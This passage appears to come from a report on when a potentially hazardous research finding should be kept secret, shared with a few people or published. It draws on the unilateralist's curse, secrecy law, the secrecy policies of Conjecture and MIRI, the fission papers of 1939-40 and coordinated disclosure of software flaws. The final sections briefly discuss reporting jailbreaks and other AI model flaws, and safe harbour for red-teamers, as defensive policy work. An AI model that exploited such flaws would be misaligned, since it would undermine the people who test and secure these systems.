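The curse can benefit the public if people are too inclined to stay silent. Suppose publication would do good, but each holder has a 90 percent chance of keeping quiet out of fear or deference. The chance that the information comes out is 10 percent with one holder and 65 percent with ten. Bostrom and colleagues accept that people acting alone may have done more good than harm over history. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a classified study of American decisions in Vietnam, although most of his peers with access presumably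 thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* lists pressures that already hold people back, such as loyalty, lawsuits and lost promotions, and argues that in most areas a general rule of deference would just add to them.

Those pressures weigh much more on employees than on the researcher in case A. Nobody can fire her, and publishing would help her career. People in her position probably disclose too readily, so Ellsberg's example is a weak reason for her to publish.

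People can also withhold information too often if any one of them can block its release. If ten co-authors must all agree to publish a useful safety result, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly objecting, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse.

A holder who knows about the unilateralist's curse can correct for it without talking to anyone. She assumes that everyone else who found the trick has decided against publishing, then re-estimates the value of publishing. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how far above zero her initial estimate should be before she acts. If true values are spread normally around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and estimates have errors of the same size, the threshold is 0.54 with two holders and 1 with four. To use this rule, she has to guess how many others have found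 the trick, because she can't ask widely without giving it away.

### Research circles joined by NDA

One possible fix is for people to sign an NDA before there is any particular secret to hear, as a researcher who writes as porby suggested in 2022 in *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*. In one of the post's hypothetical examples, which is close to case A, an independent researcher stumbles on a trick that may make models behave better in unfamiliar situations but also greatly speeds up training. The researcher knows nobody in the field well enough to confide in. The post proposes a central hub where anyone can submit work but very few people can read it. Readers would sign confidentiality contracts, and some would monitor submissions and advise the people who sent them.

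Roman Leventov, who had made a similar proposal, preferred a simpler arrangement. In it, a safety lab would run one shared space where outsiders who signed an agreement could read its private research and discuss ideas without joining the staff.

Either version would avoid Arrow's paradox, because members would promise secrecy in return for access to the whole circle, without having to judge each idea before signing. If researchers transferred their secrets to the organisation in charge, it would also own them and have access logs and perhaps the money to sue. It would still struggle to show a financial loss if someone leaked a technique it never meant to sell.

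Sharing the trick with 30 members of the circle would also raise the number of people who could leak the researcher's copy from one to 31. Any of them might decide that the benefits of publishing justify breaking the NDA. People who found the trick independently and never joined the circle would remain free to publish it.

The plan seems to have failed for lack of interest. porby asked about a dozen people in the field, who thought a hub might be useful if it took off, but it didn't solve a problem any of them had, and nobody was keen to coordinate it. porby also expected staff at large organisations to submit only what they would be willing to publish anyway. Another worry was that companies might see employees who had read other people's secrets as a legal risk, since it would be harder to show that they later reached a similar idea on their own.

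Leventov was more hopeful. Because several people had been frustrated enough to write publicly about the problem, he could not imagine his simpler space going unused. A dozen informal replies are thin evidence against his view. But porby's version needs trusted, well-informed people to give up research time to run it, so the lack of volunteers is a serious obstacle. *giving the alignment research community an edge*, a short post with a similar idea, raises the concern that governments would hack such a forum and moles would infiltrate it.

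### State secrecy over private ideas

A government can impose secrecy on people who have not signed any agreement. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 restricts data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, no matter who produced it. Such information is "born secret", meaning the restriction applies from the moment someone thinks of it.

In 1979 The Progressive, an American magazine, planned to publish an article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop publication, and Judge Warren granted a preliminary injunction in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), despite a heavy presumption against banning publication in advance. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid approaches that don't work and get a bomb sooner, though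 he didn't think it would let someone build one in a basement.

Morland's defenders relied on the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish them. Warren replied that those papers were historical and that, above all, a specific statute banned the disclosure of bomb designs. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but later courts or lawmakers could repair that mistake, whereas wrongly letting it publish might contribute to a nuclear war. He also saw no plausible reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

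The secret came out anyway. MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an encyclopedia entry on the case, recounts that physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator and identified published sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. A private citizen, Charles Hansen, then disclosed the secret in a letter to another senator, and a newspaper printed that too. The government gave up its case, and the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dismissed the appeal on 1 October. Morland's article appeared in November. The injunction had stopped one magazine, but other people could put together the same public facts, and they knew from the court case that the facts were worth looking for.

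A similar injunction would be harder to get in case A. The Atomic Energy Act covers nuclear weapons and nuclear material, not methods of training AI, so the government would lack the specific statute that Warren considered so important. The government would also have to hear about the trick before the researcher posted it.

Patent law lets the American government impose secrecy on a much wider range of technology. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office screens applications and sends sensitive ones to other agencies. If an agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. As Nestor explains, the order delays the patent and bars the applicant and anyone else who knows of the invention from disclosing it. Violators face fines or prison, and the applicant can lose the patent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention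 Secrecy* notes that the mildest orders only prohibit exports, while the strictest require secure storage and ban all disclosure. An order can apply even to an invention that a private inventor developed without government money.

Few private inventors receive a secrecy order. At the end of fiscal year 2024, 6,471 orders were in effect, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, but most such orders cover government-sponsored work. The Federation of American Scientists (2016) counted 49 new orders on private inventors in fiscal year 2016. From 2020 to 2024, the yearly figures were 21, 29, 1, 25 and 0. Nestor puts the average at less than 0.003 percent of all patent applications.

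The system catches only people who apply for a patent before disclosing their invention. In 1979 the director of the National Security Agency said that if one inventor had published in academic journals instead, there would have been "no question of a secrecy order". Inventors can also publish first and still seek a patent, because American law generally gives them a year to apply after disclosing their own invention. Since 2013, publishing first has also helped them against rivals, because a rival's later independent disclosure need not count against their application. The Act is meant to prevent disclosure, but it gives inventors who fear an order a reason to publish early.

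Inventors can't easily tell whether they risk a secrecy order, because the current list of sensitive technologies is classified. A version from 1971 included inflatable boats and solar generators. Inventors can ask for compensation, but a congressional report in 1980 found that this right was "more illusory than real". Two inventors who sued the Air Force over a secrecy order settled for $63,000 in 2015. Nestor also doubts that every order on a private inventor is constitutional, since the government is suppressing information it did not create. The Act as a whole may well survive a constitutional challenge, but inventors have trouble getting a court to consider the question.

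In 2012 the Patent Office asked for comments on extending secrecy orders to inventions that matter for economic security. A cheaper way to train AI could easily have qualified. The Federation of American Scientists' *Patent Office Weighs Patent Secrecy for “Economic Security”* objected that economic security could involve every new invention. A 2025 Patent Office notice in the Federal Register still gives national security as the test.

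National secrecy laws also leave other countries free to decide differently. The United States has patent secrecy agreements with allies such as Britain, but not with every country where someone might make the same discovery. Bostrom and colleagues warn that deferring to national laws can recreate the unilateralist's curse between countries, because the country with the most favorable view of an act is the most likely to allow it. If ten countries decide independently and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly allowing publication, the chance that at least one does is again 65 percent.

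## What can personal promises and shared norms do where no contract applies?

The researcher in case A wants a friend to check her code before she decides what to do with it. She can't realistically sue him if he talks, so she has to rely on his word. Some people keep their word because they think breaking it would be wrong, and with a close friend that may be enough. With someone she knows less well, she also has to consider what that person would lose by talking.

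### Why people keep promises that nobody can enforce

In the deterrence model, a person stays silent if G < p × L, where G is the gain from disclosing, p is the chance of discovery and L is the resulting loss. For a personal promise, L is mostly the loss of other people's trust. Suppose the friend works in AI safety, and his colleagues' trust is worth $20,000 a year to him in early drafts, invitations and job recommendations. If he expects to stay in the field for ten years, a reputation for leaking would cost him about $200,000. If an AI company would quietly pay him $100,000 for the trick, he stays silent only if he thinks the chance of discovery is above 50 percent.

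That chance depends on how many people she told. If he was the only one and the company starts using the trick, she will suspect him straight away. If she told 30 people, each of them can point to the other 29, so a promise is more credible when few people know.

The promise also weakens if the friend expects few future dealings with the people he would let down. If he plans to leave the field in three years, or thinks AGI will make his career irrelevant by then, he has only $60,000 to lose. Conjecture points out that short timelines make secrecy easier because nobody has to keep a secret for long, but they also leave less time for a bad reputation to hurt.

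Between organisations, Conjecture relies mostly on the threat that a leaker's reputation will be "forever tarnished", which it thinks is enough because alignment is a small field. The threat will probably weaken as the field grows and leakers can find colleagues who have never heard of the incident. It is also awkward to carry out, because a researcher who warns everyone that a friend leaked a training trick reveals that there is a trick worth having. The friend may be innocent, but he can't defend himself in public without discussing the trick.

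### What a good promise specifies

In *Can you keep this confidential?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Raemon argues that people are bad at both requesting and promising confidentiality, partly because they assume that keeping a secret is easy. Raemon used to blurt things out before remembering they were private, and had to learn habits to prevent it. *The right answer to "Can you keep a secret?"* adds that everyone knows the expected answer is yes, whatever the person's actual policy. The researcher therefore learns very little from the friend's bare yes.

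Someone deciding whether to share a secret would learn more by asking the listener what they would do in a difficult case. Raemon gives an example of a listener who answers this before hearing the secret. If it seriously concerned a third party, the listener would try to ask the sharer's permission before telling that person, but might have to make a judgement call if time were short. The sharer can then decide whether to go ahead.

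In case A, a good promise might be: "I won't tell anyone about the code, the 30 percent saving or the fact that you've found something, except Maya, who is checking it too. That holds until 1 March, or until someone else publishes it. I'll carry on with my own training project, which I started in May. If I come to think people are in serious danger, I'll talk to you first, but I can't promise to stay silent whatever happens."

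The friend has said what is secret, who else may know, when the promise ends and what would override it. The end date matters because case A has no natural deadline. If she still wants secrecy in March, she has to ask again, and they can discuss whether the reasons still hold. Mentioning his own project protects him if she later accuses him of taking the idea from her.

When a researcher tells a friend "Keep this between us," the request doesn't specify what the friend must keep secret or from whom. He may think it covers the code but not the news that cheaper training is possible, or that he can still tell his partner. He may also assume he can tell one trustworthy colleague if he makes the same request. If everyone told this way confides in one new person every two months, 64 people will have been told within a year, most of whom the researcher has never heard of.

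Even a careful promise can be hard to keep if the secret bears on the person's other work. Suppose someone has promised not to reveal a 30 percent saving in the cost of training AI models, and his employer asks him to forecast that cost. He must either give a forecast he believes is wrong or give a lower one that he can't explain. He may do better to decline to make the forecast, or to refuse to hear the secret in the first place.

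### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture made this kind of promise a written policy. Its staff sign NDAs that repeat the policy, and anyone who leaks deliberately is dismissed. But the policy also covers outside collaborators and is meant to help organisations trust each other, so much of it depends on people following it voluntarily.

When a project begins, its leader meets an "infohazard coordinator", who in 2022 was the company's head, Connor Leahy. They discuss what the project covers, who already knows about it and whether it should be secret (open to listed individuals), private (open to particular groups) or public. Under the policy, staff should avoid the private level where possible, because nobody can say exactly who belongs to a group.

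Inside the company, people share secret information only with those who need to know it. Colleagues outside a secret project should not even learn how many such projects exist. Project members agree in writing on anything they may tell others. They share the rest by word of mouth where they can, because documents leave traces, such as the deleted text that an online document can keep in its editing history.

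At Conjecture, it is much easier to make a project secret than to open it up. Anyone can ask for a new project to be secret, and the coordinator needs a good reason to refuse. To move it from secret to private, every member and the coordinator must agree. To make it public, every member must agree again, along with a strong majority of trusted outsiders. With so many people able to object, some harmless results will probably stay secret, but Conjecture favors secrecy because a leak could be catastrophic.

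Staff may keep secrets but should not pretend they have none. If asked directly, they should say that they follow a policy of withholding certain information and explain why. Conjecture calls this "meta-honesty". *The onion test for integrity* proposes a similar standard, in which people and institutions may keep each deeper layer of themselves private, provided that the layer above it doesn't mislead others about it. A laboratory would pass if it said "we don't discuss our training methods", but would fail if it published a few harmless projects and let visitors assume they were all it does.

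Conjecture's practical advice is close to that line. It tells staff that it is usually safer to talk about other work and not hint that an information hazard exists. This fits with meta-honesty only if they answer truthfully when someone asks. In another example, an outsider chatting over coffee mentions an idea close to a secret project. Conjecture says the employee should reveal nothing, even if the two may never meet again, but is free to find out how far the outsider has got. The outsider might feel used on learning this later, and too many such cases would undermine a policy that depends on reputation.

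The policy also treats loneliness as a security risk, because someone who feels isolated is more likely to leak. Many of Conjecture's staff were young immigrants whose social life consisted largely of talking to colleagues about work. The policy suggests giving people some work they can talk about, or telling a trusted person the outline of a project so that they can offer support. Conjecture published the policy partly so that others could adopt it. People in the field were supportive in conversation, but at least at first no other organisation publicly committed to a similar policy.

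### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, had gone further in 2018. In *2018 update*, its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep those results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because publication would bring a specific safety benefit.

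One of Soares's reasons was that MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about how to build AI that people can direct, and he thought nobody could tell in advance which insights would also make AI more powerful. Some might resemble interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation but doesn't speed it up. Others might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise a cat in a photograph but was central to discovering methods that can.

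He also reported that researchers had been avoiding ideas they had not yet checked for danger. They said they could think more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would leave the room without a long process. This supports secrecy even if most of the ideas turn out to be harmless, because researchers can discuss an idea with colleagues first and check whether it is safe before MIRI makes it public. But this evidence comes from the people who chose the policy, describing how they felt.

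MIRI expected secrecy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get feedback, and other people might waste effort rediscovering its results. Soares was not very worried about failing to help outside researchers, since few used MIRI's published theories anyway. He compared the unfinished work to the laboratory notes of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

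Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the experiment was useful, if only because it would generate data on the consequences. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the closed project Soares had been most excited about had "largely failed". Soares did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. MIRI began looking for new directions but also kept most of its other research nondisclosed by default.

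Ambitious research often fails in the open too, so we can't conclude that secrecy caused the failure. But outside critics had no chance to find a flaw in the theory during the years MIRI spent on it. They also can't tell which of Soares's three explanations is right, and someone else may try the same approach without knowing why it failed. The policy hides most of what an outsider would need to judge it, so the data Clark hoped for are poor.

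*On closed-door AI safety research* describes similar problems when AI companies keep safety work to themselves. Teams duplicate each other's work, and outside researchers have to guess what the companies are doing. A company may also release a model that would have been safer with a technique a competitor never published.

Donors face the same difficulty. By December 2020, Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $4.38 million that year, so secrecy had not cut off MIRI's funding. A funder of that size can ask questions in private, but a small donor usually can't. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, one reader asked for at least the type of each hidden project, the hours spent on it and whether it was still running. A MIRI employee, giving his own view, replied that MIRI published no exhaustive list of its work and spending more because it wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without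 justifying each one than because it feared speeding up AI. He accepted that donors who want measurable results should give less. He thought a large research push in 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet, although it produced essentially nothing.

His answer is candid, but it shows how easily outsiders can mistake an ordinary reluctance to share for caution about hazards. The reader's request also seems reasonable, because hours and project types would reveal little about how to build anything and would show donors how much of their money was spent on work they couldn't see.

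### Respecting another researcher's worry

MIRI and Conjecture could each decide what counted as hazardous in their own work, but independent researchers often disagree about whether something is hazardous or trivial. The friend in case A might think that cheaper training is harmless, or that every competent engineer already knows the trick. If everyone passes on whatever they personally consider safe, the unilateralist's curse applies, and the least cautious listener decides whether the information spreads.

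Some alignment researchers have discussed a rule against sharing information that the person who told you considers hazardous, even if you think the worry is absurd. The rule exempts anything you already knew or later discover without their help. Otherwise a stranger could stop you from discussing a well-known technique just by declaring it dangerous.

The rule, with its exception, is that if you would not otherwise have learned something before time T, you stay silent about it until T. If the friend would have found the trick himself in six months, he must keep quiet for six months. In principle, the researcher gets his advice and loses nothing by telling him, because he will speak no earlier than he would have anyway. After the six months, he is as free to speak as if she had never told him.

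He can't know what he would have found if she had never told him. Once he has heard that a 30 percent saving exists, he may drift towards the right experiments without noticing why, and then sincerely believe he found them on his own. He also has an incentive to put T early. Dated notes can show what he knew before the conversation, but not what he would have worked out on his own afterwards.

Another objection is that the rule could let the most anxious person in the field silence everyone else. Its defenders reply that only the person who shared the information can restrict it. If Alice freely describes her own research, Bob can't use the rule to stop her listeners from repeating it, even if he is worried. This resembles an ordinary duty to keep secrets, but the rule's defenders think it still needs stating. People usually accept that a friend's medical history belongs to the friend, but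 they are more likely to treat a technical hazard as a factual question and to feel free to talk once they decide the friend is wrong about it.

A listener who follows the rule can't publish a rebuttal either, even if the supposed hazard rests on an obvious mistake, so the researcher would have to seek out critics herself. This matters a great deal by Conjecture's own account, since its policy states that 99 percent of ideas are useful only as "brain food" for other people.

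### Newcomers who can't learn the rules

People inside a trusted circle can ask each other what is sensitive, but newcomers often can't. This has led to complaints in biosecurity, the field that tries to prevent pandemics, including deliberate ones. Senior specialists disagree about what counts as hazardous, and they may be unable to explain a judgement without revealing hazardous information. Junior people therefore copy their seniors' conclusions without learning the reasons. Critics say that many newcomers focus on a few approved ideas, such as protective equipment and ultraviolet light, and neglect others that may be just as good.

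Secrecy also makes it hard to argue for a policy. Buying powered respirators for 1 percent of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each, and they would last about five years. A government would want to know exactly what threat could justify that. If the advocates won't describe the threat, officials can't check whether it is realistic or whether respirators would work against it. Outsiders may be unable to tell a sound argument from a poor one, so a norm of secrecy can hide bad judgement even when everyone is acting in good faith.

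One grantmaker in the field replied that hazards are only part of the reason organisations publish little. Writing also takes time, and openness might upset donors. Organisations could safely discuss much more, such as how to strengthen the norm against biological weapons. The critics suggested a written guide to what is sensitive, a trusted person whom newcomers could ask, and a members-only forum. A guide seems the easiest to try, but it would have to be general enough not to become a list of dangerous topics.

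AI safety has a similar divide. *Has private AGI research made independent safety research ineffective already?* argues that people outside the private circles can do little useful work that is also safe to publish. Soares invited outside researchers who shared MIRI's interests to get in touch or join the staff, but that doesn't help the people MIRI turns down. Other critics fear that safety research will fall further behind if its researchers hide ideas from each other while the people building more capable AI share theirs freely. This argument was stronger when AI companies published more of their methods, but it still applies to academic research.

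### The fission papers of 1939 and 1940

The historian Spencer Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret* how physicists tried to keep a dangerous discovery secret by agreement. They failed in 1939, on the eve of the Second World War, but largely succeeded in the United States a year later.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933. When he heard in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split, he asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, to keep related work secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, suggesting that physicists might need to withhold results on the crucial question of whether a splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others. He said he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning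 his own fission experiments but not secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published evidence that fission does release neutrons.

The Columbia group had found the same thing and sent its papers to the *Physical Review* the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then persuaded Fermi, who still disliked the idea, to delay publication. On 31 March Szilard's ally Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a proposal. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, and the journals would record who had made each discovery first but wait to print the papers. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and a competing group in Washington promised to cooperate.

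Joliot's team called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, because a press report had wrongly suggested that the Washington group had announced the important result. Szilard explained the error, but Joliot still decided to publish. He believed in open science and thought a bomb was far off. He and his colleagues also doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact, which as far as they knew came from two refugees without much standing, or that privately circulated papers would stay out of German and Soviet hands. If others published first, the French could lose the credit and the money they needed to develop nuclear power.

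Most of these doubts about a promise among strangers are reasonable. Szilard's plan protected credit only if the other laboratories cooperated, and his first letter was too vague for Joliot to agree to. On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Germany and Britain alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

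After war broke out in September, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly carried on. Szilard held back one of his own papers and talked others into doing the same, one at a time. Louis Turner of Princeton withheld a paper that pointed towards plutonium, which later fuelled the Nagasaki bomb. In June 1940, two Berkeley physicists published the first step of the process Turner had described. They hadn't noticed that their work had anything to do with fission, and they broke no promise by publishing it.

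That month Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his place on a National Research Council committee to ask journal editors to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His group of physicists would release the harmless papers and circulate the sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Authors would eventually see their work in print, with its original date and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. The editors agreed, and within a few weeks the group controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

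Szilard's 1939 plan had also offered priority dates and private circulation, so those features can't explain why Breit succeeded. The war probably made the biggest difference. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier but now felt they were "essentially on a war basis". Breit also no longer needed Joliot's consent, because the French had stopped publishing and their country was falling to the German army. Finally, Breit gave the decision to editors. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through the *Physical Review*, so an author who saw no danger in a paper could no longer publish it by mistake.

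Secrecy may have affected the war. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor, and Fermi reluctantly kept the result secret. German scientists later measured the absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. But Fermi's result could also have helped the British, who did not pursue carbon either, on the advice of French scientists who had fled to England.

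AI research has no equivalent of the *Physical Review*. The researcher in case A can post her code in a few minutes without asking an editor, so a modern version of Breit's scheme would need the websites that host papers and code to cooperate, or authors to volunteer their work for review. It would also need the kind of agreement about danger that the war produced, and AI researchers still disagree about whether faster progress is dangerous.

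American physicists did not stay convinced of the need for secrecy for long after the war. *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes how nine young scientists at the University of Pennsylvania set out in the autumn of 1945 to determine how the atomic bomb worked and publish the details. By then, some of the physicists who had built the bomb were campaigning against nuclear secrecy, arguing that there was "no secret to be kept".

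## When should a finding that could do harm be published, held back or shared with a few?

The researcher in case A has no editor to decide for her. She can publish her code, hold it back or share it with a few people. The right choice depends on who could use the trick, how soon others would find it, whether anyone could act on it to prevent harm, and whether she could undo her choice if she turned out to be wrong.

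### Who could use it, and who would have found it anyway

Publication makes the most difference to people who can use a finding but would not soon have found it themselves. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) call this range the "Goldilocks zone". In case A, a developer with plenty of money but few good researchers would gain the most. A hobbyist with one graphics card has little use for a 30 percent saving, and a leading AI company may find the trick on its own.

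The form of a publication also affects who gains. An idea helps skilled teams that can write the code themselves, code helps less skilled ones, and a trained model helps people who can't afford to train their own. The researcher could therefore publish the principle without the code, but the code is only a few lines long, so someone else would probably write and post it within days.

The same questions apply to people who could prevent harm. Warning them doesn't help if they already know about the danger. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that these defenders are sometimes large technology companies, whose many AI researchers may well find an insight before any attacker does. Publishing it would then mostly help attackers.

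Researchers often argue that if they don't publish a finding, someone else will. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to set this argument aside and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. If ten teams have the same finding and each publishes because the other nine might, it comes out at once, even if all ten would have preferred to wait. That is a good reason to distrust the argument, but it can still be true. If a rival's paper really is due next month, staying silent delays the finding by only a month.

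### Where the comparison with software flaws breaks down

In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, because it feared that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called the staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Two critics, both master's students at Brown University, rebuilt the model and published it to show that withholding it was futile. One of them noted that in computer security, people often delay disclosing a software flaw by only about a month.

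Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides relied too much on the comparison. A software company can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves. Publishing the flaw after warning the company therefore tends to help defenders.

Other fields lack such easy fixes. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. AI misuse is often hard to fix in the same way. Criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which nobody can patch. Software that detects fake voices might help, but someone would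 have to run it on ordinary calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. This conclusion alone can't settle whether to publish, because they mainly consider deliberate misuse and leave out benefits of open science such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories.

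Case A differs even more from a software flaw. Lawmakers could lower a computing threshold to account for training that needs less computing, but no patch would stop developers from using the trick. The trick would also stay useful until someone found a better one, whereas a software flaw loses most of its danger once users install the fix.

### Coordinated disclosure, step by step

For flaws that someone can fix, coordinated disclosure usually goes like this:

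1. The finder privately sends the software's maker enough detail to reproduce the flaw, along with a date for publication.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and writes a patch. If it doesn't respond, the finder can ask a coordinator for help, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
3. The maker releases the patch and users install it.
4. The finder publishes the details, either some time after the patch or when the deadline passes without one.

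The deadline gives the maker a reason to fix the flaw. Without a deadline, the maker could leave it unfixed for years while the finder kept quiet.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, followed a rule of this kind from 2021. Its *90+30 policy* gave a software maker 90 days to release a patch. If the maker did, the team waited another 30 days before publishing. In November 2026 the team replaced this with a limit of 90 days from the first report, whether or not a patch exists. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the limit falls to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The table shows when the team would normally publish under each rule.

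| Patch released | 90+30 rule | Flat 90 days | Flat 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 30, 17 days before the patch |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 30, 53 days before the patch |
| Never | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 30 |

### Why the deadlines are getting shorter

AI has made it easier for attackers to find flaws, and more likely that several people will find the same one. Attackers can also use AI to work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) treats the delay as zero. Silvanovich calls this a "reasonable, though imperfect" model. If the model is right, waiting 30 days after a patch to publish the flaw's details doesn't protect anyone.

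Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to look for flaws in other people's software, is also cutting its deadlines. From January 2027, its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* will give makers 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, with 14 more on request if they are making progress. The target for flaws that attackers are already exploiting is seven days. If a maker doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator.

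Unlike Project Zero, Anthropic will generally still wait 30 days after a patch before it publishes full technical details. The delay makes sense if many attackers need the write-up to exploit the flaw, but much less if an AI model can work out how to exploit it from the patch. The two also disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect disclosure dates. Project Zero ignores severity because it doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find the flaw. But severe flaws do more damage while unfixed, so it is reasonable to push makers to fix them first.

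Some evidence suggests that rediscovery is becoming more common. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports 15 times as many duplicate submissions to one of the company's reward programmes as in 2023. This is a count, not a rate, so part of the rise may reflect more people sending reports. People hunting for rewards with similar AI tools may also duplicate each other's work more often than they duplicate an attacker's. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery too, according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*.

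Finding flaws faster doesn't mean anyone can fix them faster. ITPro cites a count of 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026, already more than double the total for 2025, and quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects software maintainers to "burn out and give up". Suppose a volunteer can fix six flaws a month but receives reports of ten. After six months, 24 are waiting, and a new report waits four months. A shorter deadline only means more flaws become public before anyone fixes them. Anthropic tries to limit this by agreeing on a pace with maintainers before it sends large batches of reports, and by including a suggested patch where it can.

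Makers also told Project Zero that harsh deadlines could push them to fix the flaws it reported before more serious ones reported by others. They worried most that a sudden switch would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers, which may be why the team is phasing in the change over more than a year.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing shows the risk of sharing findings with only a few people. From April 2026 it gave around 50 major organisations access to Mythos, a model that is very good at finding flaws, so they could secure important software first. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities by July. Anthropic had initially told them to keep their findings confidential. It relaxed the rule after critics said smaller organisations could be left exposed, according to Computing's *Anthropic softens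 restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting*.

### Reporting flaws in AI models

Coordinated disclosure is harder when the flaw is in an AI model. Someone who finds a jailbreak may have to warn several companies. A developer may be able to make the jailbreak less reliable but not remove the underlying weakness. Even a good fix can be slow to reach users. Willis (2025), of Project Zero, describes an "upstream patch gap", in which one company has a fix but the companies that build on its software haven't yet passed it on. Products built on an AI model can have the same problem, and people who have downloaded a model's weights may never update them.

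In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers didn't know which systems existed or which one to use. Only three of the 12 let people report anonymously. One form had seven fields and another had 53, so a person warning several companies had to rewrite much the same report for each one. Anthropic had argued in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* that developers should tell each other about significant risks, but Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

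FLARE-AI is a single form for reporting AI flaws. The finder first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form directs the finder to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Otherwise, the form has six required fields and a longer optional path. The finder can download the finished report or send it to whichever developers, government agencies and flaw databases they choose. FLARE-AI keeps no central store of reports that attackers could steal.

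Security researchers tried early versions of the form on flaws they had already found, and their comments improved it. It is too early to say whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes. A dangerous jailbreak sent to dozens of recipients could also leak from any of them. Longpre and colleagues leave policymakers to work out how long a deadline should be, which is difficult for a flaw that may never be completely fixed.

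### Safe harbour for people who test models

People who test AI models without permission may hesitate to report what they find, because doing so proves that they broke the terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) describe an artist who found that the image generator Midjourney could reproduce copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning. Other researchers said that uncertainty about the rules led them to delay releasing their findings or share them only with close contacts. These accounts came from informal conversations with people who had done such research, so they leave out anyone the risk deterred entirely.

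Under the 2024 proposal, companies would make two commitments. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith, including under American anti-hacking law. A technical safe harbour is a promise to make reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts, and to restore any that the company suspends by mistake. In return, testers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or looking at their private data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

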